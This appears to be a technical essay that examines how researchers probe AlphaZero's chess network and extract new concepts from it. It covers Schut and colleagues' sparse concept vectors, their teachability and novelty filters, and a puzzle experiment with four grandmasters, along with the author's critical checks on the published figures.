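The Stockfish results are harder to apply to AlphaZero. Stockfish's network is shallow and evaluates positions without proposing moves, so probe accuracy could correlate quite differently with playing strength in AlphaZero. The comparison of bishops and knights is still relevant, because one counterexample is enough to show that concepts that probes detect equally well can differ in importance.

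Maia-2 learned from human games, and the network that Lomasov and colleagues studied learned from Stockfish's evaluations. Any human concepts in these networks may come from those sources, so they don't show which concepts self-play produces. The Hex program learned through self-play, but its concepts are exact patterns of cells. King safety has no such precise definition, and positions in which it alone decides the game would be harder to build.

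AlphaZero's play also provides evidence that it uses some of the concepts. Kramnik's reading of the checkpoint games served as an informal behavioural test, and he found that mistakes over material and king safety became rarer with training. AlphaZero therefore probably uses something like these two concepts. Most of the other concepts that the probes found, including the bishop pair, lack comparable evidence.

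One could test directly whether AlphaZero uses king safety by changing its activations along the direction that a king-safety probe reads, then checking whether its value estimate and moves change as a player would expect. McGrath and colleagues did not try this. Schut and colleagues later amplified concept vectors in AlphaZero's activations while searching for ideas that people lack.

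## Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero's search and activations

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined, so they miss any idea that no player has ever had. Schut and colleagues describe the problem using two overlapping sets, machine knowledge (M) and human knowledge (H). Probes explore the overlap, M∩H, which includes concepts such as king safety. The ideas they miss are in M−H, or machine-unique knowledge.

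A program may outplay people because it calculates more, because it reasons in new ways with ideas people already have, or because it has ideas people lack. Schut and colleagues exclude calculation and count the other two advantages as machine-unique. This category is broad enough that a familiar kind of sacrifice could qualify if AlphaZero uses it where no human player would consider it.

Their standard example is a Go move that DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Move 37 of the second game astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000 (Press and Golubev, 2026, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*). We can't tell from that figure whether the move came from a new idea or from a long search.

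*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a "machine concept" more loosely, as any property whose value is given by some function of the machine. The activity of a single unit in a network would count. The paper suggests testing whether people understand such a concept by having them predict its value for new cases, such as unseen chess positions. Schut and colleagues also want the concept to help somebody play better.

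### Sorting activations into patterns

The nonnegative matrix factorisation that McGrath and colleagues tried in their 2021 preprint needs no list of concepts. In each layer, they approximated the 256 activations for every square by a weighted sum of 36 fixed patterns, called factors:

Z ≈ ΩF

Z has one row of activations for each square of each position, F contains the 36 factors, and Ω contains the weight of each factor on each square. The fitting procedure chooses F and Ω together to minimise the squared error, and neither may contain negative numbers. Factors can therefore add together but not cancel out, so each tends to resemble a recognisable part of the whole. The researchers used 10,000 random positions, or 640,000 rows, and repeated the procedure for all 20 layers, which gave 720 factors.

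To interpret a factor, the researchers looked at 50 random positions, shading each square according to the factor's weight there. Some factors seemed to track diagonal moves, with separate factors for the player's pieces and the opponent's. In the earliest layer, these covered moves of at most three squares, all towards the upper right of the board. The network needs several layers to work out a long bishop move. A factor in layer 3 showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would be useful for working out exchanges. Another appeared to mark the player's own possible moves, with better moves shaded more darkly. In one position it highlighted the capture of an undefended queen on d2.

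McGrath and colleagues also measured how strongly individual activations varied with the presence of each piece on each square, over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One activation for the square e4 responded to opposing pawns in the centre in every layer from 1 to 20, so the network seems to keep that information unchanged across those layers. Another responded to an opponent's bishop in the centre in the first layer, and to a knight on c3 attacking e4 by the last layer. Such correlations can be misleading. One activation in layer 1 depends only on the squares around e4, but it also correlated with rooks on a1 and a8, because the pattern it detects occurs mainly in openings, when the rooks are usually still in their corners.

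A sophisticated new idea would most likely be in the later layers, where most factors remained unexplained. An unexplained factor might be such an idea, but McGrath and colleagues suggest more ordinary explanations. They may have chosen the wrong number of factors, the activations for a square may no longer describe that square, or a factor may be too complex to understand without tracing it back through earlier layers. They say even a convincing interpretation needs a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input.

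Another limitation of matrix factorisation is that it favours patterns that account for a large share of the activations, whether or not they influence AlphaZero's choice of move. It also treats each position separately, so it has no obvious way to represent a plan that unfolds over several moves. Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's decisions instead.

### A concept as a direction in the activations

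Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". It is knowledge if it is useful for some task. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can identify the beaks of birds they have never seen. A concept is a unit if it contains nothing irrelevant. They represent a concept by a vector v with one weight for each activation in a layer, and look for vectors whose weights are mostly zero. The concept's score in a position is v·z, the weighted sum of the layer's activations z. A linear probe computes the same kind of sum, but here nobody supplies the answers to predict.

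From a starting position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line, the sequence of moves it rates best for both sides, and many inferior lines that it explored and rejected. Schut and colleagues assume that a plan has a reason behind it, such as making the pieces more active, and that this reason should distinguish the positions in the preferred line from those in the rejected ones. They call an idea that shows in a sequence of positions a dynamic concept, whereas a static concept, such as the presence of a bishop pair, can be recognised in a single position.

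For a preferred line and an inferior line that are both T plies long, the method looks for the vector that minimises

‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

while satisfying

v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t from 1 to T

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t plies of the preferred and inferior lines, respectively. The preferred line must score at least as high as the inferior line at every step. Minimising the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, favours vectors that use few activations, as the L1 penalty did for the probes.

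This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Schut and colleagues chose this approach because it works without labels, can use both the network and the search, and, unlike many other methods for interpreting networks, doesn't require inputs that vary smoothly. AlphaZero's inputs are mostly zeros and ones.

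A single inferior line could differ from the preferred one in accidental ways. Schut and colleagues therefore add inferior lines that branch off from the preferred line after one ply, two plies and so on, and require the same vector to satisfy all the inequalities. In the preprint's appendix, they set T to 5 or 10. In the longer lines, they stop adding branches about five plies before the end so that each inferior line is still long enough to compare. If a concept concerns only the player choosing the move, they use only every second ply, because AlphaZero flips the board after each move and the same activations describe one player's pieces and then the other's.

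#### Active plans, preventive plans and near-ties

Schut and colleagues distinguish active plans, which increase something, such as the activity of a player's pieces, from prophylactic plans, which avoid increasing something, such as the number of pieces lost. For prophylactic plans they reverse the inequality, so that the preferred line must score no higher than the inferior one.

The two versions differ only in the sign of the vector. If v satisfies the inequalities for an active plan, −v satisfies the reversed ones and has the same L1 norm. For example, reversing every sign in a vector for king safety gives a vector for king danger. Comparing lines therefore can't establish whether AlphaZero was pursuing something good or preventing something bad. This distinction affects how people describe a concept and whether researchers should add or subtract the vector when they change the network's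 activations.

AlphaZero may also choose between two equally good lines more or less by chance, without a reason that the vector could capture. Schut and colleagues therefore exclude pairs of lines with similar values and similar visit counts in the search. Their appendix gives thresholds of 0.20 for the difference in value and 10% for the difference in visits. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1, a difference of 0.20 is a tenth of a point per game, for example an expected score of 0.65 instead of 0.55.

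### A worked example with two activations

As printed, the problem has a useless solution. If every weight is zero, both lines score 0 at every step, so all the inequalities hold, and no vector has a smaller L1 norm. Schut and colleagues name their software in the preprint's appendix (cvxpy, a Python package for convex optimisation), but they state no condition that excludes the zero vector. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* prints the inequalities in the same form. Since they obtained usable vectors, they presumably had some way of excluding it. A common one is to demand a margin:

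v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ + 1

The example below assumes this margin of 1. The size doesn't matter, because a margin of 2 would double every weight without changing the vector's direction. The inequalities apply only after two lines separate, because the activations are identical at the steps they share and no margin is possible there.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and each line is two plies long. Both inferior lines diverge from the preferred line at the first move.

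| Line | After 1 ply | After 2 plies |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (3, 2) | (4, 3) |
| Inferior line A | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Inferior line B | (3, 1) | (5, 1) |

With line A alone, subtracting its activations from those of the preferred line gives (2, 1) after one ply and (3, 1) after two. The vector must satisfy

2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1
3v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1

The solution with the smallest L1 norm is v = (0.5, 0). It uses only the first activation, where the lines differ most, so a small weight is enough. Minimising the sum of squared weights instead would give (0.4, 0.2), which uses both activations. With thousands of activations, minimising the L1 norm gives a vector that uses a few of them, rather than nearly all as minimising the squares would.

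Line B shows that the first activation was the wrong explanation. After one ply it is the same in B as in the preferred line, and after two plies it is higher in B. The differences are (0, 1) and (−1, 2), which add two more conditions:

v₂ ≥ 1
−v₁ + 2v₂ ≥ 1

The solution is now v = (0, 1). The preferred line scores 2 and then 3, line A scores 1 and then 2, and line B scores 1 both times. In every comparison, the second activation is higher in the preferred line, so it is a better candidate for explaining AlphaZero's choice. A third inferior line might rule it out as well.

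### Thousands of weights and a few dozen inequalities

A real vector at layer 19 has 16,384 weights. If the lines are ten plies long and one inferior line branches off at each of the first five turns, the vector must satisfy 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 40 inequalities. With so many more weights than inequalities, a solution almost always exists, and at least one solution with the smallest norm has at most 40 nonzero weights.

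A vector that fits the position it came from would usually exist even if someone had marked a bad line as the preferred one, so the fit is no evidence that the vector represents a concept. Only testing it on other positions can show whether it does. Schut and colleagues expect many of their vectors to represent ideas that people already have, or to apply to only one position.

### Tests on concepts that people have labelled

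Before looking for new concepts, Schut and colleagues tested the optimisation on known ones. For each concept, they used positions with and without it, as the Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* describes. They used part of the data to find a vector, then checked how often its inequalities held for the rest.

At layer 19, the inequalities held in 99% of test cases for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 76% for Stockfish's evaluation terms and 92% for the Strategic Test Suite. The suite is a set of positions for testing chess engines, grouped by theme, with the best moves given.

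The figure for pieces is the least informative, because the input grids already record where every piece stands and the network has to keep that information to propose legal moves. The probing results probably explain the low figure for Stockfish's terms. Some of those terms are harder to read at the last layer of the network's main body, which is layer 19 in Schut and colleagues' numbering. A poor result for material imbalance, for example, might come from AlphaZero itself rather than from a fault in the method. The 92% for the Strategic Test Suite is the most encouraging result, because the suite is the closest of the three to the plans that Schut and colleagues wanted to find.

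The method could also find a good vector for a piece from about ten examples, far fewer than McGrath and colleagues used for their probes. This matters because a new concept starts with very few examples, all of them lines from a single position. But pieces are easy concepts, so this result doesn't establish that the lines from one position are enough to find a hard concept.

#### Amplifying a concept

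Schut and colleagues also changed the activations to test whether their vectors affect AlphaZero's play. In its simplest form, such a change is

z′ = z + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. The concept's score then rises by α times the sum of the squared weights, and the remaining layers process z′ as if the network had produced it. Pushing the activations along concept vectors in this way improved AlphaZero's performance on puzzles.

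The forum post *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* points out that researchers have used the same idea on language models. They found directions by comparing pairs of contrasting inputs, then added or subtracted those directions to control what a model wrote.

The puzzle result provides causal evidence, which the probing study lacked. McGrath and colleagues had considered changing activations but worried that this might put the network into a state it never reaches in play and produce incoherent results. Incoherent processing should make a program worse at puzzles, so an improvement suggests that the vectors correspond to something AlphaZero can use. The evidence covers only concepts that people had labelled, because nobody knows in advance which puzzles should become easier when activations are changed for a new concept.

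### What the method assumes about plans

Schut and colleagues assume that concepts are linear, which they call a strong assumption. They defend it by noting that researchers have found many complex concepts as directions in other networks. They accept that they may miss ideas that AlphaZero represents in a more complicated form, but this does little harm because they wanted examples of knowledge unique to machines, not a complete list.

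The requirement that the preferred line score at least as high at every step is also restrictive. If AlphaZero gives up a knight on the first move and wins a rook four moves later, material is lower than in a quiet alternative for most of the line and higher only at the end, so no vector for material alone can satisfy the inequalities. The method would have to find something that favours the sacrifice from the beginning, such as the exposure of the enemy king, which may explain the plan better anyway. But an idea whose effects appear only at the end of the line will be hard to find.

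#### One concept for each plan

The method finds one vector to explain each plan, though Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several concepts. A rook move might take control of a file, protect a weak pawn and prepare an attack. Nothing in the optimisation separates these concepts, so the vector may represent whichever shows up most strongly in a few activations, or blend all three and match no single idea. Adding more inferior lines helps if they share some of the plan's benefits. If a rejected line also takes control of the file but leaves the pawn weak, control of the file cannot be the whole explanation.

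*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* allows for several concepts in the same plan. It pairs Leela's activations for a starting position with those for a later position from either a good line or an inferior one. It divides the learned features into two groups. Training pushes one group to be equally active for both lines, so that it describes what the lines share, and penalizes features in the other group for being active for both, so that they describe the differences.

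The features barely separated good lines from inferior ones. A linear classifier had an F1 score of 0.57 using the features meant to capture differences and 0.54 using the common features. F1 combines the share of good lines a classifier finds with how often it is right when it labels a line good. Guessing would score about 0.5 if good and inferior lines were equally frequent. The autoencoder may have been poor, since some of its features were hardly ever active and others were active too often. Good lines in different positions may also have little in common. A vector fitted to one position can always use some difference specific to that position, while a classifier for all positions needs a difference that recurs.

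#### Plans that rest on calculation

A line can also be much better than the alternatives because of one concrete detail. If a queen move works only because it allows a fork five plies later, the difference in value will be large, so the threshold for near-ties won't exclude the line. The optimisation will still return a vector, even though the move depends on a calculation that may apply only to this position.

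*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a version of this objection about human players. Its author, a chess blogger, argues that people often know the relevant concept and notice that it applies, but reject the move because they miss a critical reply in the variations. If so, AlphaZero's preference for the move reflects better calculation, which Schut and colleagues meant to set aside. Their method can't separate concepts from calculation at this stage because it takes the preferred line from the search, which already involves calculation.

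#### Differences that have nothing to do with the plan

Press and Golubev measured how easily a comparison of good and bad lines produces an irrelevant explanation. They had language models explain moves using motifs, short pieces of code that return true or false for a position, and did not look inside a network. For each of 100 positions from master games, Stockfish 18 generated continuations after the best move, which kept a modest advantage, and after a weaker move, which lost it. The language model received four positions reached after each move and had to propose motifs that were true only after the best move.

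In one case, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the two groups perfectly, though it had little to do with why one side was better. To catch such motifs, Press and Golubev added what they call nearby negatives. These positions begin with the same good moves, but then the player with the advantage loses it by making a weaker move. The pawn is still on d6, so the motif wrongly returns true.

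They tested each motif on eight unseen positions of each of the three kinds and took the lowest of the three accuracies as its score. Motifs from Anthropic's language model Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when the model was asked for them directly. One of them required only a White queen on d1 and a Black queen on a5. The average rose to 29.6% when the model first collected general motifs that were more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, and Press and Golubev's method then chose from them.

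Even the higher figure is poor. Random answers would score about 35% on average, because accuracy in each of the three groups would vary around 50% and the score is the lowest of the three. Real motifs often score lower because positions from the same game resemble each other, so a motif tends to produce the same answer for all of them.

Schut and colleagues' use of inferior lines that branch off later offers some of the same protection as nearby negatives. If an inferior line leaves the preferred line after four plies, the first four plies are identical, so a vector can't separate the two lines by any feature of the positions they share. But the vectors can draw on thousands of activations, many of which no person can interpret, and an accidental difference in those activations would be much harder to notice than a pawn on d6.

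#### Trying the vector elsewhere

The main protection against vectors that fit only by chance is to test each one on positions not used to find it. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's search on such positions and used the vector to score the preferred line and an inferior one. If the preferred line scored at least as high at every step, they kept the position as a prototype, an example of the concept in use.

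Even a meaningless vector would have some prototypes. If each of ten comparisons were an independent coin toss, about one position in 1,000 would pass all ten, or 100 in a collection of 100,000. The true rate would probably be higher, because consecutive positions in a line are similar, so a vector that favours the preferred line at one step will often favour it at the next. Schut and colleagues therefore also required that another network could learn from a concept's prototypes, and that the concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

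## Selecting concepts that can be taught and are missing from human games

The optimisation returns far more vectors than grandmasters could study, so Schut and colleagues discarded most of them before involving people. They also narrowed down the positions the vectors came from before testing for teachability and novelty.

### Positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagree

Most positions call for moves that any strong player would find, so Schut and colleagues kept only positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the network gave their highest policy prior to different moves. According to the appendix of their 2023 preprint, the weaker version was the checkpoint after 512,000 training steps. The two versions disagreed in 3,974 positions from 1,308 games that began from a catalogue of standard openings, or about three positions per game. Ideas behind the stronger version's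 choices in these positions probably developed late in training, and the researchers expected late ideas to be complex.

The two versions are 75 Elo points apart. The preprint equates this with an expected score of 0.68 for the stronger one, but the Elo formula gives about 0.61, and a score of 0.68 would need a lead of about 131 points. The journal version also gives the difference as 75 points, so the 0.68 is probably the mistake. By either figure, the weaker version is far stronger than any person. People may therefore lack ideas that both versions have, and this selection would tend to miss them.

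Checkpoints can also disagree without any new idea being involved. In the Ruy Lopez, separate training runs came to prefer different replies that seem about equally good, and two checkpoints could differ in the same way. Requiring the preferred line to be clearly better than the inferior one should remove many of these cases. But an idea that emerges late in training may already be familiar to people. The bishop pair is clearest in AlphaZero's activations very late in training, and chess players have valued it for generations. Schut and colleagues accept that this stage makes the concepts complex but doesn't ensure that they are new to people.

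### Teaching a weaker network

To test whether a concept is teachable, Schut and colleagues trained a weaker network, the student, on a random subset of the concept's prototypes and tested it on the rest. According to the preprint's appendix, they used the top 2.5% of prototypes.

The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, because a network with random parameters couldn't learn chess from a small set of positions. The researchers measured a checkpoint's overlap with the teacher, the full AlphaZero network, as the fraction of test prototypes on which both gave their highest policy prior to the same move. For each concept, they chose the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2 as the student.

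Training then reduced the quantity

loss = Σ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x))

where the sum runs over the training prototypes x, and πₜ and πₛ are the policy priors of the teacher and the student. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(πₜ, πₛ) = Σ πₜ(a) log(πₜ(a) / πₛ(a))

This sum runs over the possible moves a. Suppose the teacher gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.53. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence falls to 0.03. It would be zero if the two networks' probabilities matched exactly.

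The student receives only positions and the teacher's move probabilities, not the concept vector. Its test score counts only the first move, although a dynamic concept concerns a sequence of moves. So a student can pass by finding the right first move without having learned the rest of the plan.

#### The control and the results

Copying a much stronger player should help a weak one on almost any position. To control for this, Schut and colleagues trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again limited to those with meaningful plans. They chose AlphaZero's games over human ones because the play is better and the positions are closer to those the network normally trains on. They tested both students on unseen prototypes and on random positions.

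In the plotted results, the student is the checkpoint after 16,000 training steps. Training on a concept's prototypes improved its moves on unseen prototypes of that concept faster than training on random positions did. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. The upper figure is 100,000 in the preprint.

The student used far fewer positions than self-play, which uses about 41 million in 10,000 steps, but it could copy good moves from a teacher, while self-play has to discover them. The students trained on random positions had the same teacher, so they provide a fairer comparison.

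The student trained on prototypes also improved more than the student trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions. This is surprising if the prototypes mainly teach one narrow idea, which should help most in positions where it applies. The prototypes may teach chess better in general, perhaps because the best move has a clearer advantage over the others.

The student's level makes this plausible. At 16,000 steps in McGrath and colleagues' study, the network still misjudged the values of the pieces. If Schut and colleagues' network developed at a similar pace, their student still had most of chess to learn, and it could have improved on the prototypes by learning basics such as piece values.

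Prototypes of a different concept would be a stricter control. If a student learned more about a concept from that concept's prototypes than from another's, general chess knowledge would be a less likely explanation. The preprint's appendix describes a related control with random vectors. According to the journal version, a random vector "would lead to no improvement". This presumably means no improvement beyond what random positions gave, since even those helped the student somewhat.

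#### What the 97.6% includes

The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The journal version attributes this figure to the rule for choosing a student, which required an overlap below 0.2. Taken literally, the rule could reject almost nothing, because a network at the very start of training would choose almost at random and fall below 0.2 on nearly any set of prototypes. The researchers also wanted a student that was competent at chess, so they may have excluded concepts for which no reasonably competent checkpoint had a low enough overlap. In that case, the 97.6% includes vectors that were never taught to a student.

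A survival rate of 2.4% is also too low to show by itself that the survivors are real concepts. If candidates only had to beat the control by more than a two-sided 95% margin of error, about 2.5% of useless ones would pass by luck. The differences in the plotted examples are significant, but choosing the best of many candidates tends to exaggerate their gains. Retesting the survivors on new prototypes, with a new student, would show how much of the improvement remains.

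The student is an earlier version of its teacher, so it has the same design and may already arrange its activations in a similar way. According to the preprint, the concepts a network can be taught may not be the same as those people can be taught. This stage could therefore have removed ideas that a grandmaster would have understood.

### Comparing the ranks of human and AlphaZero games

The test for novelty compares AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and stacked the activations of each layer in a matrix, Z, with one row for each position and one column for each activation.

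They first compared the matrices by rank, the number of independent directions among the rows. Suppose a layer has three activations, and three positions produce the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). The last row is the sum of the other two, so it adds no new direction and the rank is 2. A fourth position with the row (0, 0, 1) would raise the rank to 3, because that row is not a weighted sum of the others.

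The researchers used 17,184 positions from each source, more than the number of activations in any layer, so the number of positions does not limit the rank.

| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

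The rank for AlphaZero's games is about 5% higher than for human games at layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, and about 3% higher at layer 23, part of the output stage that produces the policy prior. Schut and colleagues took this as evidence that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts missing from human games, and looked for new concepts in these two layers.

The difference in rank at layer 19 means that at least 412 directions in AlphaZero's games (8,269 − 7,857) lie outside the space that the human positions cover, but it doesn't identify which ones. The true number could be much larger, because the human positions may also cover directions that AlphaZero's don't.

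#### Does more varied play explain the difference?

Schut and colleagues concluded that a wider variety of positions in AlphaZero's games, which longer games could produce, does not explain the difference in rank in the later layers. They argued that more variety should raise the rank of the input too, but the input rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero.

But the input rank barely reflects differences in variety. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 cells, and pawns can't stand on the first or last row, so at most 736 cells can be filled. Both input ranks are close to 736, so the grids for earlier positions and other facts seem to have added almost nothing. A collection of positions approaches this limit once nearly every kind of piece has stood on nearly every square, even if the same arrangements recur often.

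The later layers respond to combinations of pieces, as an invented activation shows:

ReLU(x + y − 1)

Suppose an activation is 1 when White has a rook on an open file and Black's king has lost its pawn shelter, and 0 otherwise. If human games contain each feature but never the two together, the activation is always 0 in those games and adds nothing to the rank of their activation matrix. A single AlphaZero game with both features could raise the rank by one, even if the combination arose by accident.

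Rank also counts a direction that matters in one position the same as a direction that matters in thousands. This makes it a loose proxy for the number of concepts, and Schut and colleagues call this interpretation informal. An idea may also need several directions, and some directions may not correspond to any idea. Comparing two sets of human games, perhaps from different decades, would show how large a difference in rank can arise without AlphaZero.

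### The novelty score

A higher rank for AlphaZero's games doesn't identify which candidate vectors are new. For that, Schut and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into basic patterns and orders them by size:

Z = UΣVᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in the layer, with one weight for each activation. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Σ contains the size of the pattern along each direction, and the columns of U record how strongly each position shows that pattern. The first directions account for most of the activations, while the last ones may matter in only a few positions.

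The novelty score measures how much better AlphaZero's directions rebuild a concept vector v than human directions do:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Here h₁ to hₖ are k directions from human games, and a₁ to aₖ are k directions from AlphaZero's games. Linear regression finds the weights β and γ that minimize each squared error. A positive score means AlphaZero's directions give a smaller error than the human ones.

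Both versions of the paper print columns of U where this formula has h and a, but those columns have the wrong length if Z has one row for each position. If the researchers used the same 17,184 positions as for the ranks, a column of U has 17,184 entries and a concept vector at layer 19 has 16,384, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The columns of V have the right length, and so would the columns of U if Z had one column for each position instead. A program would normally stop with an error if the lengths didn't match, so the mistake is probably in the notation and not in the results.

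In an invented layer with three activations, let v = (2, 3, 6), whose squared length is 49. The two leading human directions lie along the first and second activations, in that order. AlphaZero's two leading directions lie along the third and then the first.

| Directions used (k) | Error with human directions | Error with AlphaZero's directions | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3² + 6² = 45 | 2² + 3² = 13 | 32 |
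| 2 | 6² = 36 | 3² = 9 | 27 |

Using all the directions from both sources would favour the matrix with the higher rank. Schut and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of directions from each, repeated the calculation for various values of k, and kept a concept only if its score was positive every time. The vector in the example meets this test for both values of k shown. The paper plots these scores for 120 concepts from layer 19.

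The novelty score removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Out of 1,000 hypothetical candidates, 24 would pass the teachability test, and 17 or 18 of those would remain after filtering for novelty.

### Is a concept that passes new to people?

A positive score means that the chosen directions from AlphaZero's games describe the vector better than those from human games, but the idea may still appear in human games. If grandmasters use an idea occasionally and AlphaZero uses it all the time, the corresponding direction will probably be near the front of AlphaZero's list and much further down the human one. The idea could then pass the test at many values of k, even though people already know it.

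The source of the concept vectors may also bias the novelty scores towards AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues found the vectors by comparing lines that started from positions in AlphaZero's games, so the vectors tend to use activations that vary in such positions. Directions drawn from AlphaZero's games may therefore reconstruct the vectors better, even when the vectors don't represent new ideas. Researchers could check this by finding vectors for familiar concepts, such as the bishop pair, from AlphaZero's positions and calculating their novelty scores. If most of those vectors also passed, the score would mainly reflect where the vectors came from.

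Games are also an incomplete record of what people know. When a player prevents a plan, or both players understand why it would fail, the positions it would have led to are not played. Annotated games and textbooks contain many of these unplayed lines. A familiar plan that strong opponents rarely allow could therefore seem to be missing from human knowledge.

The comparison can also wrongly reject a concept that no person has ever had, because AlphaZero's network encodes both sets of games. In a position from a human game, the network may represent a plan that neither player saw. The novelty score then counts the corresponding direction as part of the human games.

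Schut and colleagues chose a numerical score partly because novelty is hard to judge in words. They note that a complex new concept may be closely related to general ideas players already know, such as sacrificing material or creating a long-term weakness, but could still be new in how it applies to a particular arrangement of pieces. They add that any description will resemble existing concepts because it has to use existing words, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

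This defence is reasonable, but it makes the claim of novelty more modest. According to the preprint, one of the ideas in its examples, provoking a weakness in the opponent's pawns, "is not new", and the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines it with other ideas.

Whether the score detects such a combination depends on how the network stores it. If a vector is the sum of two directions that human games already cover, the human directions can rebuild it perfectly once k is large enough, and the concept fails. If the network has activations that respond only when both ideas occur together, as in the example of the rook and the exposed king, human games may never trigger them and the concept can pass. An accidental arrangement of pieces that is common in AlphaZero's games and rare in human ones can pass for the same reason. The teachability test helps filter out such patterns, since learning them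 shouldn't help a student choose better moves in new positions, but it can't show that a useful combination is unfamiliar to a grandmaster.

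## The experiment with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues turned the concepts that passed their filters into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. Each puzzle was a typical example of one concept, and the player had to find AlphaZero's move. The researchers compared each player's score before and after the player studied some of AlphaZero's solutions.

### The participants

In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues thank the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, along with Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Hou, from China, won the women's world championship four times between 2010 and 2016. Vachier-Lagrave, from France, won the 2021 world championship in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Gukesh, from India, was 17 when the preprint appeared and became world champion in December 2024. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) reported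 on 6 December that he had drawn the tenth game of his title defence against Javokhir Sindarov.

The abstract of *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version, describes all four as "former or current world chess champions", which is true if the women's and blitz titles count. Only Kramnik had held the main world title when they solved the puzzles.

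Kramnik also knew AlphaZero's play unusually well. He had worked with DeepMind on the study of alternative chess rules and had compared games between AlphaZero's checkpoints for the probing study. Both versions of the paper keep the scores anonymous and number the players from 1 to 4.

### Three phases

The experiment went as follows:

1. In Phase 1, the players solved a set of puzzles without help.
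2. In Phase 2, they studied the same puzzles together with the lines that AlphaZero's search had found.
3. In Phase 3, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, again without help.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, for a total of 12 or 16 puzzles per phase. The journal version's figure of 36 to 48 puzzles per grandmaster counts the Phase 1 puzzles twice because Phase 2 repeats them, so each player saw 24 or 32 different positions.

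Each player was given different concepts, 13 in all. Schut and colleagues couldn't tell in advance which concepts people would be able to learn, so they tried many rather than testing a few on every player. But if a player made no progress on a concept, the result can't show whether it was too hard for people in general or only for that player.

According to the preprint's appendix, the players worked at home and had two hours for Phase 1, one hour for Phase 2 and two hours for Phase 3. With 12 puzzles, this allows ten minutes to solve each one and five minutes to study each solution. A player with 16 puzzles had a quarter less time per puzzle.

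Schut and colleagues taught the players only through moves. They didn't describe the concepts in words or say which puzzles belonged to the same concept, so to learn a concept, a player had to work out what the examples had in common. They chose this method because it resembles ordinary chess training, in which students solve puzzles on a theme, and because a written explanation could have been wrong.

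In every phase, the players also summarised their thinking in their own words, and a player who gave AlphaZero's move for the wrong reasons got no credit. This rule makes lucky guesses less of a problem, but the markers had to judge which reasons were wrong. If they knew which phase an answer came from, their expectations could have influenced close decisions.

### The scores

The preprint gives percentages, and the journal version gives the number of puzzles solved.

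| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 6 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 21 |

The journal version gives the fourth player's Phase 3 score as 7 of 15, which would be 47% and a gain of 9 points. But it gives the gain as 6 points, which fits 7 of 16, as does the preprint's 44%. Either the 15 is a misprint or the researchers left out one puzzle and didn't update the percentage. Using 15 would make the total 24 of 51, which is a small difference.

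All four players improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles in Phase 1 and 24 of 52 in Phase 3, so they still missed more than half. The Phase 1 score shows that a grandmaster could find some of the ideas without being taught. The network student had to start below 20%, but one of the grandmasters started at 38%.

### How likely is chance?

A common test for the difference between two proportions is

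z = (p₃ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₃))

where p₁ and p₃ are the shares solved in Phases 1 and 3, n₁ and n₃ are the numbers of puzzles, and p is the share solved in both phases together. Here p is 37/104, or 0.356, so

z = (0.462 − 0.250) / √(0.356 × 0.644 × 2/52) = 0.212 / 0.094 = 2.25

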